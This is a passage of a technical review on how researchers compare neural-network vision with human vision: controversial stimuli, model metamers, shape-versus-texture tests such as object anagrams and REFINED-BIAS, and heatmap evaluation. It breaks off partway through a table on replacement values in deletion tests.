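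- With the difference fixed at 20, the two extreme pictures are a square of 30 on 10 and a square of 100 on 80. Their ratios are 2 and 0.25. If people see more contrast in one than in the other, the difference model is wrong.
- With the ratio fixed at 1, the extremes are 20 on 10 and 100 on 50. Their differences are 10 and 50. If people see more contrast in one of these, the ratio model is wrong.

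Researchers could test a grid of these pictures because two numbers describe each one. A photograph has too many pixels for a grid, so Wang and Simoncelli used gradients to search for photographs on which two measures of image quality disagreed. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the pixels of a distorted picture and the original, while the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns.

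The experiment used 200 pairs of images, made from ten photographs with ten levels of added noise. In half of the pairs the two images had the same mean squared error, and in the other half they had the same SSIM. Five people, one of them an author, chose the better-looking image in each pair. At low noise levels they were guessing. At higher levels they agreed much more about the pairs with equal mean squared error, so mean squared error captured less of what people see than SSIM did. SSIM also had failures. In some pairs with equal SSIM, the two images had obvious and different flaws, and people disagreed about which looked worse.

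A visible difference is strong evidence against the measure that was held constant, but the absence of a visible difference is less conclusive because the search may have stopped before it found the most extreme images. Wang and Simoncelli also point out that the method can refute one measure without fully validating the other. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues later adapted it in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* to comparisons in which people can judge only a small sample of images.

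### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues extended the idea from a single quantity, such as quality, to the choice between classes. A *controversial stimulus* is an image that rival models classify differently. Suppose the aim is an image that model *A* recognises as a 7 and model *B* as a 3. They score an image *x* by:

*c*(*x*) = the smallest of *p*ᴬ(7), 1 − *p*ᴬ(3), *p*ᴮ(3) and 1 − *p*ᴮ(7)

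If *A* gives the 7 a probability of 0.95 and the 3 a probability of 0.05, while *B* gives the 3 a probability of 0.8 and the 7 a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.8. If *B* instead gave the 7 a probability of 0.6, the score would fall to 0.4. The models here assign a separate probability to each class, so two digits can both have a high probability, or none can, just as people can see two digits in a picture or none. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

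They would have preferred to choose images by expected information, as in the calculation above, but found this difficult for complex networks without strong assumptions, so they used a simpler score. At least one model is still wrong about every successful image, because people cannot agree with both models.

One experiment compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits. Most were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to assign labels. Others also learned what images of each class look like. One of these, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), has a separate image model for each digit and measures how well each of them accounts for the image it is shown. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present.

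Images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed usually looked meaningless to people, although each classifier confidently identified a digit, and this was evidence against both. One of these classifiers had even been trained with pictures that contained no digits. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with ABS, the image nearly always looked like the digit that ABS had recognised. Over the whole set of images, ABS predicted people's ratings best.

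The other experiment had 60 participants and used seven models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. JEM-20, a network trained both to classify images and to model how likely they are, predicted people's ratings best. In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

The overall rankings depend on the mixture of images. On ordinary digits alone, ABS predicted people's judgments less well than the ordinary classifiers did. JEM-20's lead over two adversarially trained networks came from the ordinary photographs, since the difference on the controversial ones was not significant. On the ordinary photographs, a network first trained on ImageNet did best. Reporting the two kinds of image separately is more informative than giving a single score for both.

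### Images that a network treats as the same

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for differences between a single network and people. *Metamers* are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. To make a metamer for a network, they recorded the activations a photograph produced in a chosen layer, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. All later layers then respond in nearly the same way, so the network gives the resulting image the same label as the photograph.

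If a network discards only information that people don't use to recognise objects, people should also recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested ten vision networks by asking people to sort metamers into 16 categories. Metamers made from early layers were usually easy to recognise. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance by the last layers, where many images looked like noise.

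Training on stylized images, which had greatly raised shape bias in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, did not make metamers easier to recognise. A network can therefore follow shape more often in cue-conflict images and still treat a photograph of a dog and unrecognisable noise as the same. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still could not fully recognise metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks.

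A constraint favouring smooth images also made an ordinary AlexNet's metamers more recognisable. The constraints in feature visualization can likewise make a network's responses look more like human vision than they are. Any description of a late layer as representing a dog's head also has to account for the unconstrained metamer, which is noise that produces the same activations.

Metamers can distinguish networks from each other as well as from people. Feather and colleagues found that how well other networks recognised a metamer was a good predictor of whether people would. Much of what a network treats as equivalent is therefore specific to that network, and its metamers are often controversial between it and other networks. Metamers can also distinguish networks that perform equally on another test. Two modified AlexNets were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but one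 had much more recognisable metamers. *MAME* describes a later method that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

Metamers can be very far from the original photograph. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, by Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2025), instead compares how models respond to tiny changes around one photograph. If **J** is the matrix of derivatives of a model's activations with respect to the pixels, and all activations are equally noisy, the model's sensitivity to a small distortion *e* is proportional to the length of **J***e*. The method searches for two distortions of equal size for which the ratio of a model's sensitivities varies most across models. For example, one model might be four times as sensitive to the first distortion as to the second, and another only a quarter as sensitive. People could then judge which distortion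 is easier to see. Two models that respond similarly to whole photographs may differ clearly on this test.

### Six models of face similarity

Several of these ideas come together in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026). Guo and colleagues compared six networks of the same design, VGG-16, that had learned different tasks:

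- identifying people, in one network from photographs and in another from computer-made faces
- compressing and reconstructing faces, again with one network for each kind of image
- working out the shape, surface, pose and lighting behind computer-made faces
- classifying ImageNet objects

They optimized whole sets of face pairs so that the networks would disagree about which pairs looked more alike. For each model, they trained separate copies from different random starting points. One copy stands in for the human participant, and another copy of the same model should predict its answers better than any rival. If *d* is that lead in correlation, the set's score for the model is −*e*^(−10*d*), and the optimization raises the average score over all models.

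The score is −0.007 with a lead of 0.5, −1 with no lead, and −7.4 when a rival is ahead by 0.2. The optimization therefore focuses mainly on separating the models that are easiest to confuse. Because the method uses separate copies of each model, a difference between models must also be larger than the ordinary variation between two trainings of the same model. The method does not try to separate layers within a network. On the optimized faces, layers of different models made clearly different predictions, but neighbouring layers of the same model remained hard to tell apart.

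Altogether, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by similarity. Each person saw either random or optimized faces from one of three families: computer-made faces seen from the front, the same kind of faces turned to different angles, or realistic faces from an image generator.

| Faces | What random faces showed | Best models on optimized faces |
|---|---|---|
| computer-made, frontal | no significant differences | four models, ahead of two trained on computer-made faces |
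| computer-made, turned | some differences | inferring shape and lighting; reconstructing photographs |
| realistic | identifying people from photographs was best | identifying people from photographs; classifying objects |

Optimization helped most with frontal faces, where random pairs had not separated any of the models. With realistic faces, random pairs were already varied enough to identify the best model. For each kind of face, optimization mostly widened the gaps between models without changing their ranking. The ranking differed between kinds of face, so a test with only one kind would have supported a different theory of face perception. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the results, three models tied for first place, and none predicted people's responses nearly as well as other people's responses did.

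### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, copies of the models also took the place of people. The optimized sets identified the right model more often than the random ones in all three families. Avitan and Golan (2025) used a similar simulation in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* to check a common way of comparing networks with people.

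Avitan and Golan started with a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. Researchers often fit each network to such answers with a linear transformation that stretches and mixes its features, then count the network that best predicts new answers as the most human-like. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to about 4.5 million human answers. They then treated each network in turn as the truth, used it to generate artificial answers as variable as people's, and refitted all 20 networks to those answers.

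The network that had produced the answers should have come first in every simulation, but it did so in fewer than 80% of them, even with 4.2 million training trials. With 100,000 trials, the figure was below 50%. With ten more candidate networks, it levelled off near 70%. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP often came first when other networks had produced the answers.

Giving every network the same number of adjustable values did not help. Restricting the transformation made it easier to identify the right network, but all the networks then predicted people less accurately. A more flexible transformation seems to improve predictions partly by removing differences between networks, which moves their predictions towards the top row of the information table.

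Avitan and Golan recommend using images designed to make the networks disagree. Their own simulations drew images at random, so they do not measure how much designed images would help. Guo and colleagues got encouraging results in a simulation, but they did not fit the networks to the answers. Flexible fitting might remove some of the disagreements created by optimizing the images.

### Heatmap methods and masked images

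In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) use behaviour to choose among heatmap methods. They keep only the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how accurately a network or person recognises each masked image. The pattern of which images are easy and which are hard matters most.

An experiment with people shows why accuracy alone is not enough. When only the object was visible, people were right 93% of the time, but the pattern of their performance across images had a correlation of 0.38 with the pattern for complete photographs. The older Bubbles method shows people random parts of an image many times to find which parts help them. Masks based on it gave lower accuracy, 83% in one condition, but a higher correlation, 0.56.

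Muzellec and colleagues ranked 12 heatmap methods by comparing networks with each other. They paired each of 11 networks with the one whose pattern of accuracy was most similar. They then masked images using the partner's heatmaps, showed the masked images to both networks and correlated the networks' patterns of accuracy. As a check, they compared the two networks' heatmaps directly. For ResNet-50, methods that gave the two networks more similar heatmaps also tended to produce more similar behaviour, with a correlation of 0.70.

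Of the 12 methods, a version of SmoothGrad had the highest average correlation, 0.73, and deconvolution had the lowest, 0.66, so the methods differed little. Only these two were tested in the human experiment, in which 56 people saw masked versions of 40 photographs. People were more accurate with the SmoothGrad masks than with Bubbles masks. Their pattern of accuracy across images was also somewhat closer to the pattern for complete photographs, but that difference was not statistically significant. The network's own accuracy on its masked images predicted people's pattern on complete photographs about as well as the Bubbles data did, and the Bubbles data had required tens of thousands of human trials.

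This makes MAPS a promising way to generate hypotheses about human vision. It is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it measures agreement between two systems. An edge detector, which uses only the image, would produce identical heatmaps for both networks and score perfectly on the direct comparison. A faithful heatmap could also score badly if the network relied on something that people and other networks ignore.

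### Finding images on which heatmaps disagree

MAPS used ordinary photographs and did not select them for disagreement between the 12 methods. Selecting for disagreement would mean treating two heatmap methods as rival accounts of one network and testing their predictions against the network's output. Each heatmap would have to make a definite prediction, and most do not. Integrated gradients, for example, fixes the sum of the values over the whole image, but the values inside a dog's head need not add up to the drop in score from covering the head.

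The simplest prediction uses only the ranking. If a heatmap gives one region a higher total than another region of the same size and shape, covering the first should lower the score more. A test could then have four steps:

1. Compute both heatmaps for many photographs.
2. Find pairs of regions that the two heatmaps rank in opposite orders, such as a dog's head and its collar.
3. Cover each region in turn and see which one lowers the network's score more.
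4. Repeat with other replacement values, and count the result only if the order stays the same.

A standard deletion test uses many of its steps on regions that both methods rank alike, which this test would skip. It would also need no human participants, and the network would produce the same output every time. The main uncertainty would be whether the drop came from lost information or from the cover itself.

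The cover could also favour one of the methods being compared. An occlusion heatmap made with a grey square records how grey squares change the score, so it would do very well in a test that uses grey squares, even if they lowered the score mainly by adding false evidence. Evaluators would therefore have to use an intervention that none of the methods uses. They could also start with planted features, for which they already know which region matters.

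The result would need careful reporting, because the disputed cases are unusual by design. Suppose two methods agree on 95 of 100 pairs of regions, and one of them is right on four of the other five. That method is clearly better on the disputed pairs, but over all 100 it is right only three more times than its rival. A researcher choosing a method for everyday use would need both the disputed-pair and overall results.

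### Quirks and missing candidates

Optimization can find images on which two networks disagree for uninteresting reasons. Golan and colleagues' unrecognisable digits expose real failures, but may reveal little about how the networks process ordinary digits. They reply that unfamiliar images severely test the assumptions a model uses to generalize. They also repeated the search starting from real digits, and ABS kept its advantage.

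Each of their models was also a single trained network, so disagreement over an image might result from an accident of one training run. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk with their separate copies. They also kept the images face-like by limiting how far the computer-made faces could vary and by penalizing realistic faces that a face detector did not recognise. These limits make the results more relevant to ordinary images but may rule out the images that would separate the models best.

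The number of class pairs also limits this method. Golan and colleagues made images for all 90 ordered pairs of digits for each pair of models. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 999,000 ordered pairs, so researchers would have to sample from them.

More fundamentally, these methods can separate only the candidate models that researchers include. Avitan and Golan note that in real comparisons with people, the true model is not among the candidates. Comparing the best-performing candidate with the best achievable prediction can show that the candidate is missing something, as it did for digits and faces, but not what it is missing.

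*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows how overlooking a candidate explanation can mislead. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It did very well and also coped with several new styles of drawing, so it seemed to have learned what a closed outline is. They then tried a BagNet, which uses image patches too small to contain a whole outline. It still classified most of the pictures correctly by using local details. Both accounts of the ResNet-50, that it followed the whole outline and that it used local details, therefore predicted good performance on the original test.

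Under their checklist, researchers should separate differences in how systems are built from differences in what they do, test people and machines under comparable conditions, and distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a task from those that are merely sufficient. Researchers should also test whether a mechanism generalizes and avoid assuming that a machine solves a task the way a person would. In the outline experiment, following the whole contour was sufficient but not necessary for good performance. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need pictures that keep the local details the same but change the overall shape, such as object anagrams, which rearrange the same pieces into different objects.

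## Shape and texture measured again with other images, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, several studies have used new images to test whether convolutional networks trained on ImageNet follow texture. The earliest, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022), kept the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues but faded out the backgrounds. Object anagrams, which came later, are a larger change.

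Style transfer applies a texture to the whole image, so a cat with elephant skin also has elephant skin as its background. In the word-learning experiments with children that gave shape bias its name, the texture covers only the toy. The tasks also differ, since a child compares several objects while a network picks a class from a fixed list.

Tartaglini and colleagues imitated the child's task with sets of three images: an anchor, an image with the same shape but another texture, and an image with the same texture but another shape. They compared the images' activations in the network's second-to-last layer and counted a shape decision if the same-shape image was more similar to the anchor than the same-texture image was. Unlike in the original scoring, every trial counts, so a score of 50% means no preference.

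### Fading out the background

With the original images, a ResNet-50 made shape decisions in 2% of trials, compared with about 20% under the original scoring. Its score rose as the background faded, reaching slightly above 50% when the background was fully white. Vision transformers reached 70–80%, as did a network trained on video from a camera worn by one child. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using the DINO method, came close to 100%. Tartaglini and colleagues found much the same pattern when they applied the original scoring to the networks trained with labels, so the change seems to have come from the images rather than the new task.

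An untrained ResNet-50 also had a strong shape bias on these images. The anchor and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, so overlapping pixels may have caused the bias. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore shrank the objects and moved them to random positions. All the networks still chose the shape match more than half the time.

They then combined 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes with 16 new textures. The networks chose shape less often, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 scored close to 50%, so this version of the test was the least biased toward shape or texture. The trained ResNet-50 chose shape more often than the untrained one, so training on ImageNet had increased its tendency to group objects by shape.

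Two earlier studies, by Baker and colleagues and by Geirhos and colleagues, also filled silhouettes with textures, and the networks they tested tended to classify the images by texture. These textures came directly from other photographs and could erase details such as a cat's eyes and add recognizable parts of another object, whereas style transfer preserves some of the original object's inner detail.

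Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on images with the background texture masked out. Shape-bias scores rose substantially across the networks, and for ordinary networks masking raised the score about as much as training on stylized images did. Masking leaves the object's shape the same, so they reasoned that the score should barely change if it measured how well a network represents shape.

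The reasoning is slightly too strict, since a plain background also makes the outline easier to see, and a preference can change when one cue becomes more noticeable. But the result shows that a shape-bias score measures a network's response to a particular set of pictures, not a fixed property of the network.

### Object anagrams

Doshi and colleagues wanted a test that a network could pass only by using the arrangement of an object's parts. Their test uses object anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures have the same fur, colours and small edges inside the pieces.

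A diffusion model, a type of image generator, makes the pairs. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Each step has three parts:

1. Estimate the noise to remove so that the picture looks more like a wolf.
2. Rearrange the 16 pieces and estimate the noise to remove so that the result looks more like an elephant.
3. Put the second estimate back into the original order, combine it with the first and update the picture.

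The test has 72 pairs covering nine animals. The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing among the nine animals would score 1.2% on average (1/9 × 1/9). Both pictures must be correct because a network that ignored the arrangement would give them the same answer. If it answered "wolf" for both pictures in the pair above, or "elephant" for both, it would get one right but earn no credit for the pair.

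A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which has the same design but was trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were 76.4% and 75.0%, so you can't tell from ordinary accuracy how well a network uses the arrangement of parts. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7% (12 pairs). That is five pairs fewer than the first transformer, and the difference could be due to chance.

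For SigLIP, Doshi and colleagues compared each picture with written category names, while for the other transformer they used its ImageNet classes, grouped into the nine animals. This difference in method could account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61.1% using ImageNet classes, and EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on captions, scored 77.8%.

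The prompts specified paintings in black on a grey background. Networks trained on huge web collections have probably seen this style more often than networks trained on ImageNet, so a low score could also partly reflect unfamiliarity with it.

A network might also pass by recognising small features that appear where two pieces meet. Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets, which use only small image patches, including patches that span the joins. The BagNets solved between one and four of the 72 pairs. But the largest patch was 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a piece, so this control does not rule out a network that recognises a head made of two or three neighbouring pieces without using the rest of the animal.

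Experiments on DINOv2 suggest that it combines distant pieces of an image. When Doshi and colleagues limited attention in one of its middle layers to patches one or two steps away, the model's score dropped sharply. Blocking attention to nearby patches instead had little effect.

Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but changed the anagram score little. Across all 86 networks, the two scores correlated at 0.64. The anagram score predicted four other results better than shape bias did, including robustness to noise (0.81 against 0.62) and reliance on the object rather than the background (0.76 against 0.32). Some of this may reflect general ability, since stronger networks often do better on many tests.

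### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues altogether. They made three criticisms of the cue-conflict images and the way people classified them:

- The texture includes colours and pieces of contour, so a "texture" answer may follow something else.
- The texture also fills the background, which gives it a larger area than the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that show outlines, which may have encouraged shape answers.

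In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues showed 20 people each picture for 200 milliseconds and had them choose among written category names or answer "not clear". To remove texture, the researchers used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the picture to grey, and shape by shuffling tiles. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and networks kept.

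| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Some of these figures appear elsewhere in the paper as plain accuracies, but for the basic ResNet-50 the difference would be less than five points. The finer shuffle, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape suppression, lowered accuracy the most for both people and networks. They conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape and is not inherently biased towards texture.

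The 16 coarse categories may make texture look less important, because categories such as cats and airplanes are easy to tell apart without fine surface detail. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture smoothed and 24% with the tiles shuffled. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes; the exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall. But the loss from smoothing was nearly double the loss on the 16 categories.

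### Unequal strengths

Comparing smoothing with shuffling is fair only if they remove similar amounts of texture and shape. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 photographs. Their texture measure combines local variation in brightness with the energy in fine detail, and their shape measure compares edges before and after the change.

| Alteration | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
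| bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| box blur | 19% | 36% |
| 6 × 6 shuffle | 100% | 18% |

The smoothing filter removed about half of the texture (48 points) and lowered accuracy by 20 points, while the shuffle removed more than four fifths of the shape (82 points) and lowered accuracy by 72. One possible adjustment is to divide each loss of accuracy by the amount removed, which gives about 0.4 for smoothing and 0.9 for shuffling. By this calculation, local shape still matters more.

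But the calculation wrongly assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line. In a separate control, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 92% with 2 × 2 tiles, 55% with 4 × 4 and 7% with 8 × 8. Removing most of the texture might also lower accuracy far more than removing half of it. This is hard to check because the blur in the table that left only 19% of the texture also destroyed most of the shape. The two measures also have no common unit. When Jiang and colleagues tried to match the strengths of blurring and warping, they found greater reliance on texture.

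The figure of 100% for texture after shuffling also does not reflect the extra fine detail added by the joins between tiles, because both parts of the texture measure have a maximum of 1. To estimate the effect of the joins, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%. Shuffling reduced it to 7%, so most of the remaining loss came from moving the tiles. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, however, accuracy was 87.0% with the lines from a 4 × 4 grid and 83.7% with full shuffling. The lines may account for most of that loss, but they also interrupt real contours.

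### Medical and satellite images

The same method works on pictures for which nobody could make a sensible cue-conflict image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five sets of medical images, including blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays, and five sets of satellite or aerial photographs.

The medical networks generally depended more on colour than networks trained on everyday photographs, except those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Shuffling hurt the medical networks less. Smoothing texture caused large losses on all five sets of aerial photographs, where fields and residential areas often look like repeating patterns. Removing colour also hurt performance on these sets.

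These comparisons are more reliable than the one between shape and texture because each compares the effect of the same operation across subjects. They suggest that what a network relies on depends on what it has to distinguish as well as on its design. Pretraining on ImageNet changed the aerial results, in some cases reducing the loss from smoothing texture or removing colour by up to 20%.

### Separate pictures for shape and texture

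Kim and colleagues found that even people have difficulty recognising both cues in the standard conflict images, identifying the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They made a replacement test suite, REFINED-BIAS, which shows the two cues in separate pictures.

Each shape picture shows, in white on black, the contours that remain after the object is isolated and its surface blurred. Each texture picture consists of patches cut from inside the object and rearranged to fill the frame. The shape pictures cover ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, and the texture pictures cover ten, such as strawberry and brain coral. People recognised 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures.

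A network's *sensitivity* to a cue depends on where the correct class comes in its ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

sensitivity = average over all pictures of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth for three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Preference for texture is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

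For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. The sensitivities in their appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give a preference of 0.50. By either figure, the network has no clear preference for shape or texture on these images.

The separate scores also show when a ratio misleadingly suggests that a network is much better at recognising shape. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape preference of 0.74 on cue-conflict images, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary network, but on the new pictures it was less sensitive than the ordinary network to both shape (0.43 compared with 0.56) and texture (0.50 compared with 0.57). When Kim and colleagues stored networks' parameters with less precision, shape preference on the cue-conflict test also rose while sensitivity to both cues fell.

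A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72, so the shape pictures seem to require information from a larger area.

### Selected classes and expected answers

The preference score in REFINED-BIAS compares a network's sensitivity to shape in some classes with its sensitivity to texture in others, whereas a conflict test puts conflicting cues in the same image. A score of 0.50 means that ResNet-50 recognises clocks and similar objects from white contours about as well as it recognises strawberries and similar objects from their surfaces. It doesn't show how much either cue contributes to recognising an ordinary photograph of a clock, or which cue would determine the network's answer if the clock had the surface of a strawberry.

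Kim and colleagues chose classes with a very distinctive shape or texture. They argue that a test needs such classes because otherwise a failure may only mean that the cue was uninformative. But their main validation experiment shows that the results depend on this choice.

For that experiment, Kim and colleagues took 31 specially trained ResNet-50 networks in five groups and predicted how each kind of training would affect the preference for shape. Four kinds, including training on stylized images and training on mixtures of photographs, should increase it, and adversarial training should not affect it. REFINED-BIAS produced all five expected results, while the cue-conflict images produced only the increase from training with distorted textures. With less distinctive classes, however, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training had a significant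 effect.

Agreement with expectations is good evidence only if the expectations are correct, and other results give them mixed support. Doshi and colleagues also found that adversarial training barely changed their anagram score. But training on stylized images barely changed it either, although Kim and colleagues expected that training to favour shape. Feather and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, which suggests that it changes the features a network uses. Two of the five groups also contained only three networks each.

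Kim and colleagues checked the rival tests against the same expectations. On the images by Tartaglini and colleagues, none of the five kinds of training had a significant effect. The suppression method of Burgert and colleagues also did not detect most of the expected shifts. This may mean that those tests are less reliable, or that training helps with contours but not with the other kinds of shape.

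### What each test says about ResNet-50

The tests used several trained copies of ResNet-50, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Test | What counts as shape | Result for ResNet-50 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues | the object layout that style transfer preserves | 22% of answers that match a cue match the shape | prefers texture |
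| the same images in sets of three, Tartaglini and colleagues | the shape of the same source object | 2% shape decisions | strongly prefers texture |
| the same sets with white backgrounds, Tartaglini and colleagues | the shape of the same source object | slightly over 50% shape decisions | slightly prefers shape |
| object anagrams, Doshi and colleagues | the arrangement of 16 pieces | both pictures right in 16.7% of pairs | makes little use of arrangement |
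| cue suppression, Burgert and colleagues | overall layout (3 × 3 tiles) or parts (6 × 6 tiles) | keeps 83% and 28% of accuracy, and 80% without texture | relies on local shape |
| REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues | contours in white on black | sensitivity of 0.563 to shape and 0.568 to texture | uses both about equally well |

These results conflict less than their interpretations suggest. The anagrams and the coarse shuffle both indicate that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends little on how large parts are arranged. The main disagreement is about smaller structures, a few dozen pixels wide, which the finer shuffle breaks up.

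Whether such structures count as shape depends on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count contours and parts as local shape. A network that recognises cats by ears and short stretches of fur could look texture-biased under the first definition and shape-reliant under the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original experiment may have detected a reliance on local shape.

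### A defence of the cue-conflict test

A defender of the original test can accept nearly all of these results. The test measures whether a network prefers shape or texture when the two conflict, so a study of how much the network relies on each cannot refute it. Such conflicts also matter outside the laboratory, for example when an object has an unusual surface.

The textured background is less of a flaw from this point of view. People saw the same backgrounds and still nearly always followed the shape. Tartaglini and colleagues mention, as one possible explanation, that a network follows texture because it cannot separate an object from its background. If so, that is a real difference from human vision.

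The comparison with people is the weaker part of the defence. People could barely identify many of the textures, so the test gave them less of a choice between cues than it was meant to. The outline icons may have pushed them further towards shape. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words but did not show conflict images, so we can't tell from their experiment how large any such effect was.

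The networks had classified all the source photographs correctly, but one or both cues may be unrecognizable after style transfer. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks usually match neither cue in these images when all 1,000 classes are available.

The original result therefore supports only the claim that, when texture covered the whole picture and the outline suggested another class, the convolutional networks of 2018 usually chose the texture's class if they chose either of the two. It does not establish that they recognised ordinary photographs mainly by texture.

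Researchers still use the shape-bias score, and a higher score sometimes goes with better performance on other shape tests. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs that were at first blurred, pale and low in contrast, then gradually became clearer, much as a child's vision develops. On one large collection of photographs, this raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. Gradual changes in contrast contributed more than changes in blur or colour.

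Lu and colleagues then used pictures in which the elements of a scene form a large hidden shape. The version of their network with the strongest shape bias identified the shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, which also has a high shape bias, identified it in only 14.3%. Two methods of raising shape bias can therefore have different effects on another test of shape.

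### Vision-language models

Models that handle both images and text have done well on some of these tests. A CLIP transformer came closest to people in the suppression experiment, and caption-trained transformers were among the best at object anagrams. Kim and colleagues also found a significant preference for shape in three versions of CLIP, a preference that tests with cue-conflict images mostly did not detect.

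Three general-purpose assistants did poorly on the hidden shapes, although Lu and colleagues told them to look for the shape. GPT-4o named it in 15.2% of the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama-4-Scout in 12.5%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures describe models available in 2025.

GPT-4o did far better in another test of shape from the same year. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into separate dots or short lines and removed some of them. People recognised half of the objects when only 35% of the fragments remained. Most of the more than 1,000 other models performed barely above chance, but GPT-4o came close to the human level without any training on the task. Among the other models, those trained on more images generally did better.

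Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained networks to join fragmented outlines, which gave the networks a higher shape bias than those trained specifically to favour shape. Joining fragments is therefore one of the abilities that can raise the cue-conflict score.

The two results for GPT-4o are compatible because the pictures differ in what surrounds the shape. The broken outlines appear without a scene, so the shape is the only thing to recognize. In the hidden-shape pictures, a village or a forest is also a reasonable answer. GPT-4o may have answered based on the scene despite its instructions, or it may have failed to group such varied elements into a shape. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by keeping the elements in the same positions and replacing the scene with a meaningless background.

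## How the replacement value decides which heatmap method wins, 2024 to 2026

Tests of shape and texture gave different results for ResNet-50 partly because they used different images. Similarly, deletion tests can rank heatmap methods differently depending on what researchers put in place of the removed pixels. SmoothGrad did well in some of the earlier tests and badly in others, but those tests also differed in whether researchers retrained the network. A model with only two pixels shows how the replacement value alone can change the ranking.

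### A model with two pixels

Suppose a model computes a score *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ from the brightness of two pixels, and a picture has *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₂ = 1, so the score is 6. The plain gradient is the change in score per unit of brightness, which is 1 for the first pixel and 2 for the second. Another common heatmap, gradient-times-input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness and gets 4 and 2, so it ranks the first pixel higher, while the plain gradient ranks the second higher.

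Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 4 points and setting the second to zero lowers it by 2, so gradient-times-input ranks the pixels correctly. Darkening the first pixel by 1 lowers the score by 1 point and darkening the second by 1 lowers it by 2, so the plain gradient ranks them correctly. The table gives the scores as the pixels change in each heatmap's order, along with the normalized area under the curve, where smaller is better.

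| Change to each pixel | Gradient-times-input | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
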